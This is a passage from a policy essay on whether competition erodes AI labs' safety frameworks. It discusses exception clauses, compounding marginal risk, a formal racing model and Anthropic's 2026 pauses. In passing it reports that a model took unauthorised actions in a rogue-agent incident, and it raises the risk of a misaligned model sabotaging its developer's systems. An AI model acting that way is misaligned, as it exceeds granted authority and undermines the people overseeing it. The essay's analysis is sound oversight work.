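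OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception with clearer conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made such an announcement, and its August pause over Astra went in the opposite direction. The company may drop the clause in its rewrite of the framework.

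Google DeepMind's exception is broader than OpenAI's. The company wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The wording doesn't specify how far the others must fall behind, and it doesn't require an announcement. There is no clear public case of Google DeepMind using the exception, but outsiders could easily miss one. OpenAI's clause is much easier to monitor, because OpenAI would break its own rule if it relaxed its limits without announcing it.

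### How small increases add up

The marginal risk argument holds that a company may release a model if it adds little to the danger that other models already pose. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each accepts a 10% increase over the risk it finds. The total risk rises by 61%:

$$1.1^5\approx 1.61$$

If each of the five developers did this four times a year, the risk would be almost seven times as high by the end of the year. Each developer would still have kept to its 10% limit, because each new release raises the baseline for the next. Similarly, a training limit based on the current model's harm rate carries over that model's faults. To keep the total increase to 10%, the five developers would have to measure from a fixed date and add less than 2% each.

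The marginal-risk argument can fail even when each developer calculates its own risk correctly. Suppose five models would help an attacker equally well, and the attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any single model changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully say its marginal risk is zero. Yet if all five added good safeguards, the danger would largely disappear. Anthropic defines the comparison by the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, but the companies that make those systems can avoid those risks.

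The argument is weaker still for sabotage by a misaligned model. An attacker who can already use one chatbot may gain little from another, but a company that gives a dangerous model access to its own systems creates a new opportunity for sabotage, however reckless its competitors are.

Anthropic replies that a lone pause could also make things worse. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Suppose a competitor's model would expose the company's customers to twice as much risk. A pause would then raise the total risk if more than half of them switched, and lower it if fewer did. The effect also depends on how long the pause lasts, what the company learns during it, and whether competitors follow.

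The pauses in the summer of 2026 provide a little evidence against the idea that any pause at all is too damaging to a company. When OpenAI paused some work in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic soon disclosed a pause of several weeks in training some unreleased models after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Neither company visibly lost its place at the front of the industry. These pauses were short, partial and close together, so they don't show much about what would happen if one company stopped for a year.

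### What a model of the race predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formalizes the worry about racing with a model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

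The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, $e$. At 0, a team is equally happy if a competitor safely wins. At 1, it considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the best choice for each, given that the others reason in the same way, is:

$$s=\frac{c}{1+e(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of teams, and $s$ can't go above 1. When a team takes more precautions, its victory becomes safer but less likely. More competitors, or more hostile ones, make losing a bigger concern, so the team takes fewer precautions. If capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 33% with two teams and 67% with five. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers their average chance of disaster to 44%.

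The model also predicts that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 60% if no team knows even its own capability and 67% if each team knows its own. A weak team that knows it is weak will take bigger risks to catch up. This is a reason to be careful about publishing how far ahead a company is, but it doesn't count against publishing its safeguards.

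These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every precaution slows a company down, and that no customer or regulator rewards safety. Real companies release many models and can change course after an accident. The model is more relevant to pauses in training, which clearly slow a company down, than to many ordinary safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about weapons, for example, may barely slow a company down. The model also describes a single choice, so it doesn't predict that any particular company's limit will loosen year after year. That prediction would require the further assumption that competitors are becoming more numerous, more hostile or closer together.

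### Evidence against a steady decline

Anthropic has sometimes delayed a release when competition alone would have favored going ahead. In April 2026 it sold Claude Opus 4.7 while conceding that its Mythos Preview was better. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the stronger model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of safety concerns. Nolan (2026) describes the general release of Fable 5 in June as a considerable step for a company that had at first thought such models too dangerous to release.

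That release, two months later, may not mean the tolerance had loosened at all, because the safeguards had changed too. Anthropic built filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. The public got a more capable model without most of its extra hacking ability, at least until someone found a way past the filters.

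According to Mowshowitz, Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic held back in August, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have held it back for safety, but it may also have built the model specifically for internal work. Keeping the model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but doesn't prevent it from speeding up AI research or sabotaging the company's systems. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly.

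Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams paused work on new features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. This is better evidence of a changed priority than a public statement, because the company had to delay new features to do it.

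On November 30, Anthropic went further. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay in training. The difference matters because a company that pauses only its releases can keep improving its models in private and end the pause further ahead. To judge the pause, outsiders will need to know which models it covered, what had to improve before it ended, and whether Anthropic changed those conditions during the pause.

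Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also make limits stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", but says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. His November essay gives an example from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for this. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first.

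In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's strategy also pushes others to race toward superintelligence, and that a company could lead on safety from second place. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practice badly inadequate, so a race toward it doesn't justify the extra speed. Relying on imitation is also a problem, because if other companies copied Anthropic's first policy, they may also copy version 3.0 and give up their own unconditional promises.

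Others doubt Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for slower development in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown could benefit a leading company by preserving its position. But that motive would explain the call for others to slow down better than Anthropic's own delays, which gave competitors a chance to catch up.

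These episodes don't fit a steady decline well. Anthropic's written promises became weaker in important ways in 2026, while several of its decisions became more cautious. Mowshowitz expects leading developers in general to act similarly, finding a way around a threshold that a harmless model technically crosses but treating an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. Written limits are most useful when the people in charge make bad decisions, so this pattern is reassuring only as long as their judgment stays good.

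### Did competition cause the changes?

The evidence that competition caused a change is strongest for the February rewrite. Anthropic wrote that a "collective action problem" drove the new approach, and described its fear that less careful developers would pull ahead. The company was responding to competition it expected as well as competition it already faced. This explanation doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to release a particular model that the old policy would have stopped.

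The evidence that competition loosened the reworded thresholds is much weaker. Anthropic said that it wanted the weapons threshold to match the danger more closely and found the research threshold hard to define. Both reasons are plausible, and no public document shows that a competitor's release prompted either change. There is also no public evidence that competition explains why the filters for biological weapons were off for some of Anthropic's contractors for eleven months. Comparing policy texts would not have revealed that gap, so a search for loosening limits has to cover daily practice too.

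An outsider could easily have blamed competition when xAI dropped its numeric limits, although the European Code of Practice is at least as likely an explanation. Comparing dates won't settle such questions. Major developers release models so often that almost any policy change will fall within a few weeks of a competitor's launch. Anthropic has published only nine versions of its policy, far too few for a convincing statistical test. A company that wanted to show that competition wasn't loosening its limits could keep five records:

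1. Every version of the limit, with each change marked as looser, tighter or clearer and the reason for it.
2. The verdict on the next major model under both the old and new rules. If the verdicts differ, the change mattered, whatever the company intended.
3. The releases and training runs that were awaiting a decision when someone proposed the change.
4. Every exception, including safeguards that staff switched off or never switched on, with the person who approved it and the date it ended.
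5. Earlier drafts of the change, and any discussion of competitors in the advice that executives received.

The company could publish most of the first four, with dangerous details removed. The drafts and advice would be the best evidence of motive, but they contain commercial secrets, so embedded evaluators are better placed to read them. METR's staff at Anthropic could compare the drafts with the company's published reasons and report whether anyone discussed competitors, without revealing what they said.
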